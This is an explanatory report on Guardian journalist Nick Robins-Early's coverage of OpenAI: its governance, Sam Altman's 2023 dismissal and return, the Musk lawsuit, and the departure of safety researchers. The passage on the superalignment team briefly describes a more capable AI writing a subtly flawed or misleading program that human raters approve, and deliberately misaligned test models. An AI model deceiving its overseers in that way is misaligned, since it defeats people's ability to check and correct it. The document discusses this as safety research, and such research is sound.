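# Nick Robins-Early's Guardian reporting on OpenAI governance, safety departures and whistleblowers

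## The reporter, the newspaper and how OpenAI was governed

Nick Robins-Early is a New York journalist who has covered OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for the Guardian. His coverage concerns a series of disputes that began in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later. Safety researchers left the company during 2024, and in June of that year a group of current and former AI workers published an open letter asking for freedom to warn the public about the technology. In spring 2026, a California jury heard a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its founding purpose.

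OpenAI's unusual governance underlies all of these. In 2023 a charity controlled the company, and the charity's directors had a duty to put the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of profit. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

### Robins-Early and the Guardian's coverage

The Guardian's one-line biography of Robins-Early, which Bridgehead Communications reproduces in a directory of journalists, describes a reporter in New York who covers "extremism, disinformation, tech and world news". AI is one part of that beat. Bridgehead, which tracks British health coverage, picked up a Robins-Early article as recently as 26 August 2026.

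Independent citations confirm that Robins-Early wrote or co-wrote two articles about OpenAI. The Guardian published "OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks in open letter" on 4 June 2024, the day the letter came out, and an ethics blog quotes its opening under Robins-Early's name. "Judge cuts off Musk's AI doomsday talk as his testimony ends in OpenAI case", written with Dara Kerr, dates from 30 April 2026. Both articles drew on public material, an open letter and courtroom testimony, so they are easier to check than stories that rely on unnamed insiders, as much of the reporting on OpenAI has had to do.

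Robins-Early is confirmed to have written at least two Guardian stories about OpenAI, covering the open letter and the trial. As a technology reporter at a daily paper, he very probably wrote more about the most discussed company in the field, but that isn't enough to credit him with any particular story. Other reporters wrote several of the Guardian's best-known pieces on these events. Dan Milmo and Blake Montgomery wrote the November 2023 story on the revolt of OpenAI's staff. Alex Hern wrote a newsletter in May 2024 on the departures from its safety teams. In January 2026 Aisha Down reported on the changing forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped to organise the open letter. The paper's whole record on OpenAI should therefore not be praised or criticised as one person's work.

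### From charity to capped-profit company

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. According to *OpenAI's alignment problem*, an essay Casey Newton published in Platformer during the November 2023 crisis, they chose this form after ruling out two others. They saw no practical way to get a government project going, and they rejected an ordinary start-up because they did not want a single for-profit company to hold the technology they hoped to build. OpenAI's early tax filings, which Fortune (2026) collected, gave its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and included a wish to help the world build safe AI.

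OpenAI's trouble was money. The founders set out to raise $1 billion, but it is unclear whether they ever did. Musk's share is also uncertain. Press accounts say he claimed to have given $50 million or $100 million, while his later lawsuit concerned contributions of $44 million. Musk left the board in February 2018. *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (Allyn, 2023), written for the American broadcaster NPR, recounts that around the same time OpenAI's leaders were realizing how much computing power advanced AI would need and how much it would cost.

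Their answer, in March 2019, was to create a commercial arm under the charity. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling fixed in advance, and anything above that belonged to the charity. For the first round of investors, the ceiling was 100 times the sum invested, so someone who put in $10 million could take out as much as $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

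A ceiling that high does nothing to an investor's incentives until the company has become enormously profitable. Below it, a capped investor wants growth just as much as any other investor does. The cap settled who would own a vast fortune if one ever arrived. For the years before that, the protection had to come from the rules about control, and OpenAI set out several of them in the same announcement:

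- The charity's board controlled the company, whose first legal obligation was to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles for developing AGI.
- Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this obligation came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. The paperwork began with large purple boxes to make sure that nobody missed the point.
- Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time.
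- Where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, only directors without a stake could vote.

OpenAI also reserved the right to change the design "as the world changes", a phrase that mattered later.

Microsoft then became the main source of funds. It began with $1 billion and had raised its commitment to $13 billion by 2023. In return, the Fletcher School says in a 2026 article on OpenAI's change of structure, Microsoft received a portion of future profits, capped at 100 times its initial investment. Microsoft did not receive a board seat.

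By 2023, the charity owned and controlled a managing company, which in turn controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company that did the commercial work. A holding company for employees and other investors owned most of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft had a minority interest. The people with most of the money at stake had no vote on who ran the business, which was decided by people who were supposed to disregard the money.

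### Why a board dispute was a safety question

Altman described this arrangement to Congress as a safeguard. He submitted *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) on 22 June 2023, when senators were considering how to regulate AI. In the passage reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*, he told them that each director had to act "in furtherance of its mission", which he defined as safe AGI that is broadly beneficial. The charity's principal beneficiary, he wrote, "is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

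Such an obligation is called a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. Directors of an ordinary American company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that objected to OpenAI's later restructuring, the 2019 design replaced that duty by having the commercial company take on the charity's duties by contract, so its managers also had to put the mission first. The charity had full management control, so its directors could act on the duty. If they failed to, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, could go to court. The campaign presents the old structure as favorably as it can to support its case, but on these points its account agrees with what OpenAI published in 2019 and what Altman told the Senate.

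The directors had correspondingly wide powers. They could dismiss the chief executive, as Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* (2023) noted, quoting the New York Times. Karen Brenner of New York University's Stern School of Business told Fortune (2023) that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally", without having to consult investors. Newton wrote in Platformer that the directors could also halt OpenAI's work on AGI altogether. Less than two months before the crisis, he had asked one of them, Helen Toner, on stage whether she would ever use that power, and she demurred.

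An ordinary board judges whether the chief executive is good for the shareholders, who can replace the directors if they keep getting it wrong, but OpenAI's directors had to judge whether Altman was good for the safe development of AGI, and no investor could vote them out. They also depended on management for much of what they knew. If a chief executive kept information from them, even information unrelated to safety, that weakened the main internal check on the company's conduct. The board's stated reason for dismissing Altman, a lack of candour, therefore bears on AI safety whatever the particular disagreements were.

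OpenAI's mission could be achieved even if OpenAI failed. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." The aim was for AGI to go well, whoever built it. OpenAI's 2019 announcement repeated a Charter commitment to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even with no payout to investors, if that would avoid a race in which safety suffered. A director who took this literally could think it right to damage the company. Newton argued that the directors were stewards of the institution as well as the mission, and that they had failed entirely in the first role. The founding documents do not settle the disagreement, since a safety-minded laboratory that destroys itself also loses its influence over how others build AGI.

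### Where the design was weak

In 2019 OpenAI's board had eight members, five of them from outside the company. Three directors left during 2023: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a technology investor; and Will Hurd, a former congressman who was running for president. By November six remained. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI, while Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley did not. Altman had assured the Senate in his testimony five months earlier that the board "remains majority independent", but it was now evenly split. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without notice or a formal meeting, so four people could decide who ran the company.

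The board also could not make employees stay or investors pay. OpenAI had created its commercial arm partly to offer staff something like start-up equity. This gave employees a direct interest in the company's value, which the directors had to subordinate to the mission. The staff grew from about 100 in 2019 to 770 by November 2023. Most of them were hired into a business that was growing very fast, and Newton judged that ChatGPT's success had turned the charity into "an afterthought" in their minds. Allyn describes two camps inside the company, one loyal to the founding ideal and the other to the usual Silicon Valley method of releasing products quickly to win a market. The formal structure put the first camp in charge, but the second had most of the leverage because researchers could leave and investors could withhold the next round of funding.

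Later investors used that leverage openly. In late 2024, according to the Fletcher School, a group of them invested $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business. Altman based his case for change on how much money the work needed. In a letter quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, he wrote that it "currently requires hundreds of billions of dollars" and might one day need trillions.

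OpenAI no longer has the structure it had in 2023. Since 28 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the commercial company has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. It no longer caps returns. At the time of the change, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, so on paper it keeps its main power over the company. The wording of the mission has also changed. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofits at Tufts University, told Fortune in 2026 that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, which he thinks will make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety.

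### The Guardian's agreement with OpenAI

The Guardian has since become a business partner of the company it reports on. On 14 February 2025 OpenAI (2025) and Guardian Media Group, the newspaper's publisher, announced what both called a strategic partnership. ChatGPT would give its users, then 300 million a week, summaries of Guardian journalism with attribution and links to the paper. The Guardian would adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to organisations, "across the business" and use it to develop products and tools. The deal covered archive journalism as well as new reporting, according to the publisher's statement as reported by Press Gazette. OpenAI promised "extended" summaries, while the Guardian described them as "short" and accompanied by extracts.

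Press Gazette reported that the Guardian would receive compensation for the use of its journalism, and InPublishing, a magazine for the publishing trade, reported that the group's wider aim was to secure "fair compensation and attribution" from technology businesses. In its announcement, OpenAI did not disclose the sum or whether it may train its models on Guardian articles, and it did not mention how the paper would cover OpenAI. Such agreements were common by then. The Associated Press had made one in 2023, and Engadget's *The Guardian is the latest news organization to partner with OpenAI* described the deals that followed as a flood that included many of the leading English-language publishers.

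The February 2025 agreement cannot have shaped the Guardian's 2023 and 2024 reporting on Altman's dismissal and the safety departures, or Robins-Early's story on the open letter, which appeared eight months before the deal. The dates do not rule out an influence on the trial report with Kerr, which was published more than a year after the agreement.

The sharpest public criticism of the agreement came in 2026, and it accused the Guardian of hypocrisy rather than soft coverage. The paper had printed a comment piece by the historian Rutger Bregman under a headline that urged readers to quit ChatGPT. Bregman asked them to cancel their subscriptions, citing the American immigration agency ICE's use of a screening tool powered by ChatGPT and OpenAI's part in a $125 million lobbying effort against state regulation of AI. *The Guardian's hypocrisy over OpenAI*, published in the British magazine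 The New World, pointed out that the paper was promoting a boycott of its own partner and quoted Carole Cadwalladr, a former Observer journalist, who wrote that "this rank hypocrisy stinks".

The charge has some force as a point about consistency, but the appeal is evidence against bias in OpenAI's favour. A publisher paid to keep quiet about OpenAI would be unlikely to run an appeal to cut off the company's revenue. But Bregman is an outside contributor, and the paper could publish fierce opinion pieces even as its news editors became more cautious. If the agreement affects news coverage, the effect is most likely to be in what the paper leaves out, such as a leak nobody pursues or a story kept short, and readers cannot see those decisions.

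Court reporting leaves less room for that kind of influence. Reporters from many organisations sat through Musk's testimony, so readers can check the Guardian's account for omissions or slant against theirs and the transcript. They cannot do this with an exclusive story about OpenAI's internal conduct, so they have more reason to look for a disclosure of the agreement and for documents that can be checked independently. Comparison with other newspapers also helps less than it once did, because many of their publishers have signed agreements with OpenAI too.

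## The removal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

### The five days

Four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on a video call around noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November 2023, with at most ten minutes' warning. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The other two members were Altman and Brockman, who chaired the board and learned of the decision afterwards. In OpenAI's announcement that afternoon (OpenAI, 2023), the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no example.

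Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors had removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours. Microsoft had received little notice. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% and that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was committed to the partnership and "to Mira and the team".

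Over the weekend Altman and Brockman went back to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati wanted to rehire them both. The board instead replaced her on Sunday with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. The directors had also met Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. Sutskever confirmed those talks under oath in 2026 and said he had been "not excited" about the idea, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive turned down the merger.

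On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman, Brockman and several colleagues would run a new AI research group there. The same day, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless every director resigned. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that morning that more than 500 of 700 employees had signed. The count rose to 745 out of 770. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote.

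The two sides reached an agreement late on 21 November, California time. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also became a member. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

### Why the legal power was not enough

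Nobody seriously disputed the four directors' power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make the staff stay. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a long-term agreement that, in Nadella's words on the Friday, gave it "full access to everything we need". Once Nadella had offered jobs to the whole staff, Microsoft could have rebuilt much of OpenAI inside an ordinary corporation, where the nonprofit board would have had no say. The directors could stand by their decision and keep control of a nearly empty company, or give way.

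Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a sale of existing shares at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion, roughly three times the April figure, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Money alone does not explain why they signed the letter, which criticised the directors' competence and said they had produced no evidence and had been willing to destroy the company. But the board, which had to disregard profit, was asking people with large unrealised gains to accept its decision. Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown, told Fortune (2023) that "perhaps the pressure to monetize this technology is just too great".

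The directors made their position worse by saying so little. Sutskever had set out the case against Altman in a 52-page document, but the staff received only a sentence about candour. The directors had an obvious reason for secrecy beforehand, since Altman could have used any warning to rally support. McCauley later testified, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup." Secrecy afterwards is harder to defend, because by Monday the board needed the staff's trust more than surprise.

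Later testimony casts doubt on the frequent reading of the letter as a vote of confidence in Altman's character. Murati said she thought Altman had at times deceived her, but she wanted him to remain chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Two of the most prominent signatories therefore backed Altman's return despite serious complaints about him. It is not known how many of the other 743 felt the same.

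### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024, but not a full report.

WilmerHale concluded that the 17 November announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". It found that the directors removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its research or its finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hurriedly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns, and had not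 foreseen that the decision would destabilise the company.

That last phrase means only that Altman's conduct didn't oblige the board to dismiss him. A board may still choose to dismiss a chief executive in such cases, and most dismissals are of this kind. WilmerHale's published findings establish that the directors believed what they wrote about Altman's candour, but not whether he had been candid. Taylor nevertheless announced that the board had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI", and Altman regained his seat as a director.

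The published version came from a committee of the board installed by the deal that restored Altman, and outsiders cannot compare it with the evidence. *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (Techlife News, 2024) quoted a statement from Toner and McCauley, who had spoken to the investigators, that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable." For two years, the argument remained one between the published summary and former directors' recollections.

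### Musk v. Altman

The participants later testified under oath in a lawsuit Musk had brought over a different matter. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had turned a charity he had funded into a business that enriched its insiders. When the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, only his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, reported that Musk had donated $38 million and wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, the for-profit company unwound, and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts.

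OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had supported a for-profit arm, wanted to control it himself, and was now trying to damage a competitor to his own company, xAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman told the jury a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI. He also argued that it had produced an "extremely large charity". By then, the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, according to the estimate OpenAI's lawyers used.

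Altman's 2023 dismissal was used as evidence of his character in Musk's court case against OpenAI. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) describes Musk's position that he stopped funding OpenAI because of deceptive conduct that the board later noticed too.

Robins-Early and Kerr reported for the Guardian on the last day of Musk's testimony, 30 April, when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cut short his talk of AI doom. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* quotes her as saying, "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case." When Musk's lawyer objected that the risk was real, she said it was ironic that his client was building a company in the same field. She also barred Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk had called as an expert, from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's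 *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The ruling made sense in a case about a charity's assets, but it meant that jurors would hear whether OpenAI's managers followed their own safety procedures without hearing how much might depend on those procedures.

Many of the witnesses had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, who left the board in 2023, works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. But Sutskever also held a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion, so he had a lot to lose by harming the company.

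### The explanations, tested

The board's stated reason for removing Altman, a lack of candour, is the best-supported explanation. Toner testified by video that no single incident led to the vote. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her describing a "pattern of behavior" that concerned "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Sutskever, who had spent about a year gathering evidence, confirmed that he had written of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of Altman setting executives against one another.

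Murati made a similar complaint in recorded testimony, describing Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Toner had already accused Altman in May 2024 of not telling the board about the release of ChatGPT or his ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund. Zilis supported her account of the ChatGPT release, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" that it had happened without any communication to them.

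These accounts are not independent. Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", and Toner said the process began when Sutskever approached her. If Sutskever was wrong about something, the other directors may have picked up the mistake from him. However, Murati was describing her own dealings with Altman, and the board experienced the trouble over ChatGPT's release directly.

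Altman denied the charge. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there were times in his life when he had not, and he acknowledged that business associates had called him a liar. His best defence may be that, as WilmerHale found, the directors never gave him a chance to respond. The 52-page case against him is best read as an accusation, since it was prepared without his side.

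Much early reporting described the removal as a dispute over safety, with Sutskever resisting Altman because he was commercialising AI too fast. Bloomberg's anonymous sources gave that account, and the technology journalist Kara Swisher wrote of a "misalignment" between the profit and nonprofit camps. WilmerHale contradicted the simple version of this account, finding that the removal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Shear also denied during the crisis that a specific disagreement about safety was the reason.

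But the complaints about Altman's candour were partly about safety. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Toner had alleged in 2024 that he gave directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. Directors whose job was to oversee safety believed they could not rely on what they heard about it. They could believe this without thinking a particular product was dangerous, so WilmerHale could reject product safety as the motive without settling the wider concern.

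Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and misled colleagues about whether it needed one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was paid $1,500 an hour, and OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on his ignorance of AI.

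Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified mainly about the aftermath. She worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. She left after OpenAI dissolved her team in late 2024, and said the mission would be hard to achieve without that kind of work. On cross-examination, she accepted that commercial AI needed vast computing power, but said the mission did not necessarily need it. Her testimony supports the view that priorities shifted after Altman's return, but is little help in explaining why four directors voted to remove him.

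In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a research paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's restraint. Altman objected, and accounts during the crisis presented the quarrel as a trigger for his removal. In March 2024 he conceded that he could have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care". The paper cannot have been the origin of the removal, because Sutskever had been considering it for at least a year before the vote. The quarrel may still have given the directors another example of what they already suspected, or made Toner more willing to act.

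Toner and McCauley had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and part of which treats advanced AI as a leading danger to humanity. Critics inferred that ideologues had seized the company. The approach to Anthropic fits this theory best, though OpenAI's Charter had long contemplated joining forces with a like-minded laboratory. But the removal also needed the votes of Sutskever and D'Angelo, neither of whom was known as a member of the movement, and the theory doesn't explain Murati's complaints, which were about management. Convictions about AI may have affected how much damage some directors were prepared to risk, but no document or testimony made public so far shows whether they did or by how much.

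### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers was free to reach her own decision. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she adopted the jury's verdict, finding "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and dismissed the case.

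The legal ground was the statute of limitations, which gave Musk three years to sue after learning of the conduct he complained about. The jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The Decoder (2026) examined the verdict form and found that jurors had answered only the questions about timing.

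The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust. Nor did it decide whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, since their decision was never one of Musk's claims. OpenAI won the case without any finding on whether Altman had been truthful or had lied. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", which goes well beyond what the jurors decided. Musk also overreached when he replied that nobody following the case could doubt the theft, only when it happened. He announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

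At the trial, named witnesses made statements under oath about November 2023 that had previously circulated through anonymous sources and podcasts. No judge or jury has ruled on which statements to believe.

### Whether the nonprofit can still dismiss the chief executive

In October 2025 OpenAI changed the structure through which its directors had removed Altman, turning the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring only after securing conditions. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N. Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, listed the same powers and a commitment to put the safety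 mission before the company's financial interests.

These powers apply to directors. In a Delaware corporation the board ordinarily hires and dismisses the chief executive, so a nonprofit that wanted Altman gone would have to persuade the company's board or replace it. That may be easy in practice, because Neowin reported at the time of the change that the nonprofit's directors would also sit on the company's board, to avoid "fragmented governance". Critics worry about this overlap because people who run a business are poorly placed to police it on behalf of a charity. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the for-profit. Altman's removal in November 2023 is the obvious counterexample, although it was reversed after five days.

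The nonprofit's safety and security committee can now also stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the restructuring "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the original plan. Blocking a release would cause less upheaval than dismissing a popular chief executive, so directors might be willing to do it.

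The leverage that defeated the board in 2023 has since grown. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time of the verdict and was preparing to sell shares to the public. On paper, the nonprofit can still have a chief executive dismissed, but employees can still resign, and a public listing would add shareholders who could sell as soon as they heard the news. Of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, only D'Angelo was still on the board when the new structure took effect.

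## Safety researchers leave OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

Sutskever lost his seat on the board after his defeat in November 2023. He also never went back to the superalignment team, a research group he had led with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend). By late May 2024 both men had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Other safety researchers left over the next two years, some in protest. Fortune reported on several of the early departures.

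### Supervising something smarter than the supervisor

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly by asking people to judge its answers and adjusting the model toward the ones they preferred. Leike helped to invent this technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It depends on the judges recognizing a good answer. A person can tell whether a summary of a news story is fair, but might not notice that a long computer program written by a system far more capable than any expert has a hidden flaw or is designed to mislead. If the person approved the program, the training would reward it.

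In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), Leike and Sutskever admitted that the company had no way to control a superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which they thought could arrive within the decade. They gave themselves four years to find a solution.

They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to apply it to more capable systems. The plan depended on whether people could trust that first automated researcher, so the team proposed to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, and to study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

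In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for a human supervisor, which let the researchers study the problem of supervising a superintelligence before one existed. The comparison is imperfect because people could still check the stronger model's answers themselves.

### The computing pledge

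Such research needs many specialised chips. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The New Yorker later put the potential value of that compute at more than a billion dollars.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power. It got a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions. All six sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares.

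In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into OpenAI. According to extracts in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

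The pledge was vague enough to leave OpenAI some defence. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the end. OpenAI had also promised a share of the computing power it owned in July 2023, which would shrink as a part of the total as the company bought more chips. On the 5% reading, the team would be owed only 2% of the total once the total had grown two and a half times. OpenAI had also made the promise to the problem rather than to the team, and had written that it expected many teams to contribute. But Murati's reported answer doesn't fit any of these defences, because someone who thought the company was keeping its promise would have told Leike so.

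By then, the promise had already helped OpenAI keep staff. Leike told the New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

### May 2024

OpenAI (2024) announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May. Altman called him "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation" and named Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, as the new chief scientist. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial".

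That statement is hard to reconcile with his testimony two years later that Altman's conduct was not conducive to safe AGI. He may have trusted his colleagues more than he trusted Altman, or he may have been being polite as he left. He also had little basis for judging how the team was doing, since, according to Kahn's sources, he had no access to its work after November.

Leike had resigned too, and on Friday 17 May he explained why. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted his central charge that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

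Five of Kahn's sources backed Leike and said the chip shortage grew worse after Altman's return. Another said the team had faced it from the start. Both accounts could be right, since a team that was short of chips in the autumn would have had even less chance of getting them once Sutskever, the only member with enough standing to argue for it, had gone.

OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. It said the work would continue as part of its wider research. A reasonable argument for this is that safety researchers who sit with the people building a model can find its faults early and may influence it more than a separate group could. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and described an approach built on "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step".

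Their answer mostly addresses a different problem, though. Testing catches faults that people can recognise, but Leike and Sutskever had set up the team because they expected that people would eventually be unable to recognise them. Dispersing the staff also removed the only group whose budget outsiders could compare with a public promise. OpenAI may have continued much of the research, but the replies Fortune quoted gave no figures for staff or computing power, so outsiders could not tell how much.

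### Kokotajlo's count

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 after losing trust in OpenAI's leadership. That August, he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said.

This estimate comes from one former employee, Kokotajlo, who tracked the later exits from outside the company. "AGI safety" has no sharp boundary, and he said that some members of the dissolved team had moved to other teams where they could pursue similar projects. He could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. He also did not compare the losses with turnover in the rest of OpenAI, which matters because AI companies constantly hire each other's researchers.

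Still, the estimate is plausible. Goldman named ten people who had left, including Leike and the co-founders Sutskever and John Schulman. Adding Kokotajlo makes eleven of the roughly fourteen departures that his figures imply. In the statement Fortune quoted, an OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute the count, but said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate about the risks was crucial.

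In October, Meyer (2024) overstated the number, writing in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that it "had become clear" by August that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left. Kokotajlo had counted only those concerned with future, much more capable systems. His figures left out the people OpenAI employed to work on the safety of the models it was already selling.

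The prominent researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the loss mattered little because they considered AGI decades away and the talk of extinction overblown. Goldman pointed out, however, that researchers on AGI safety had produced some of the best methods for controlling existing models, such as stopping them from writing malware. Losing those researchers may harm a company well before AGI arrives.

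### Miles Brundage

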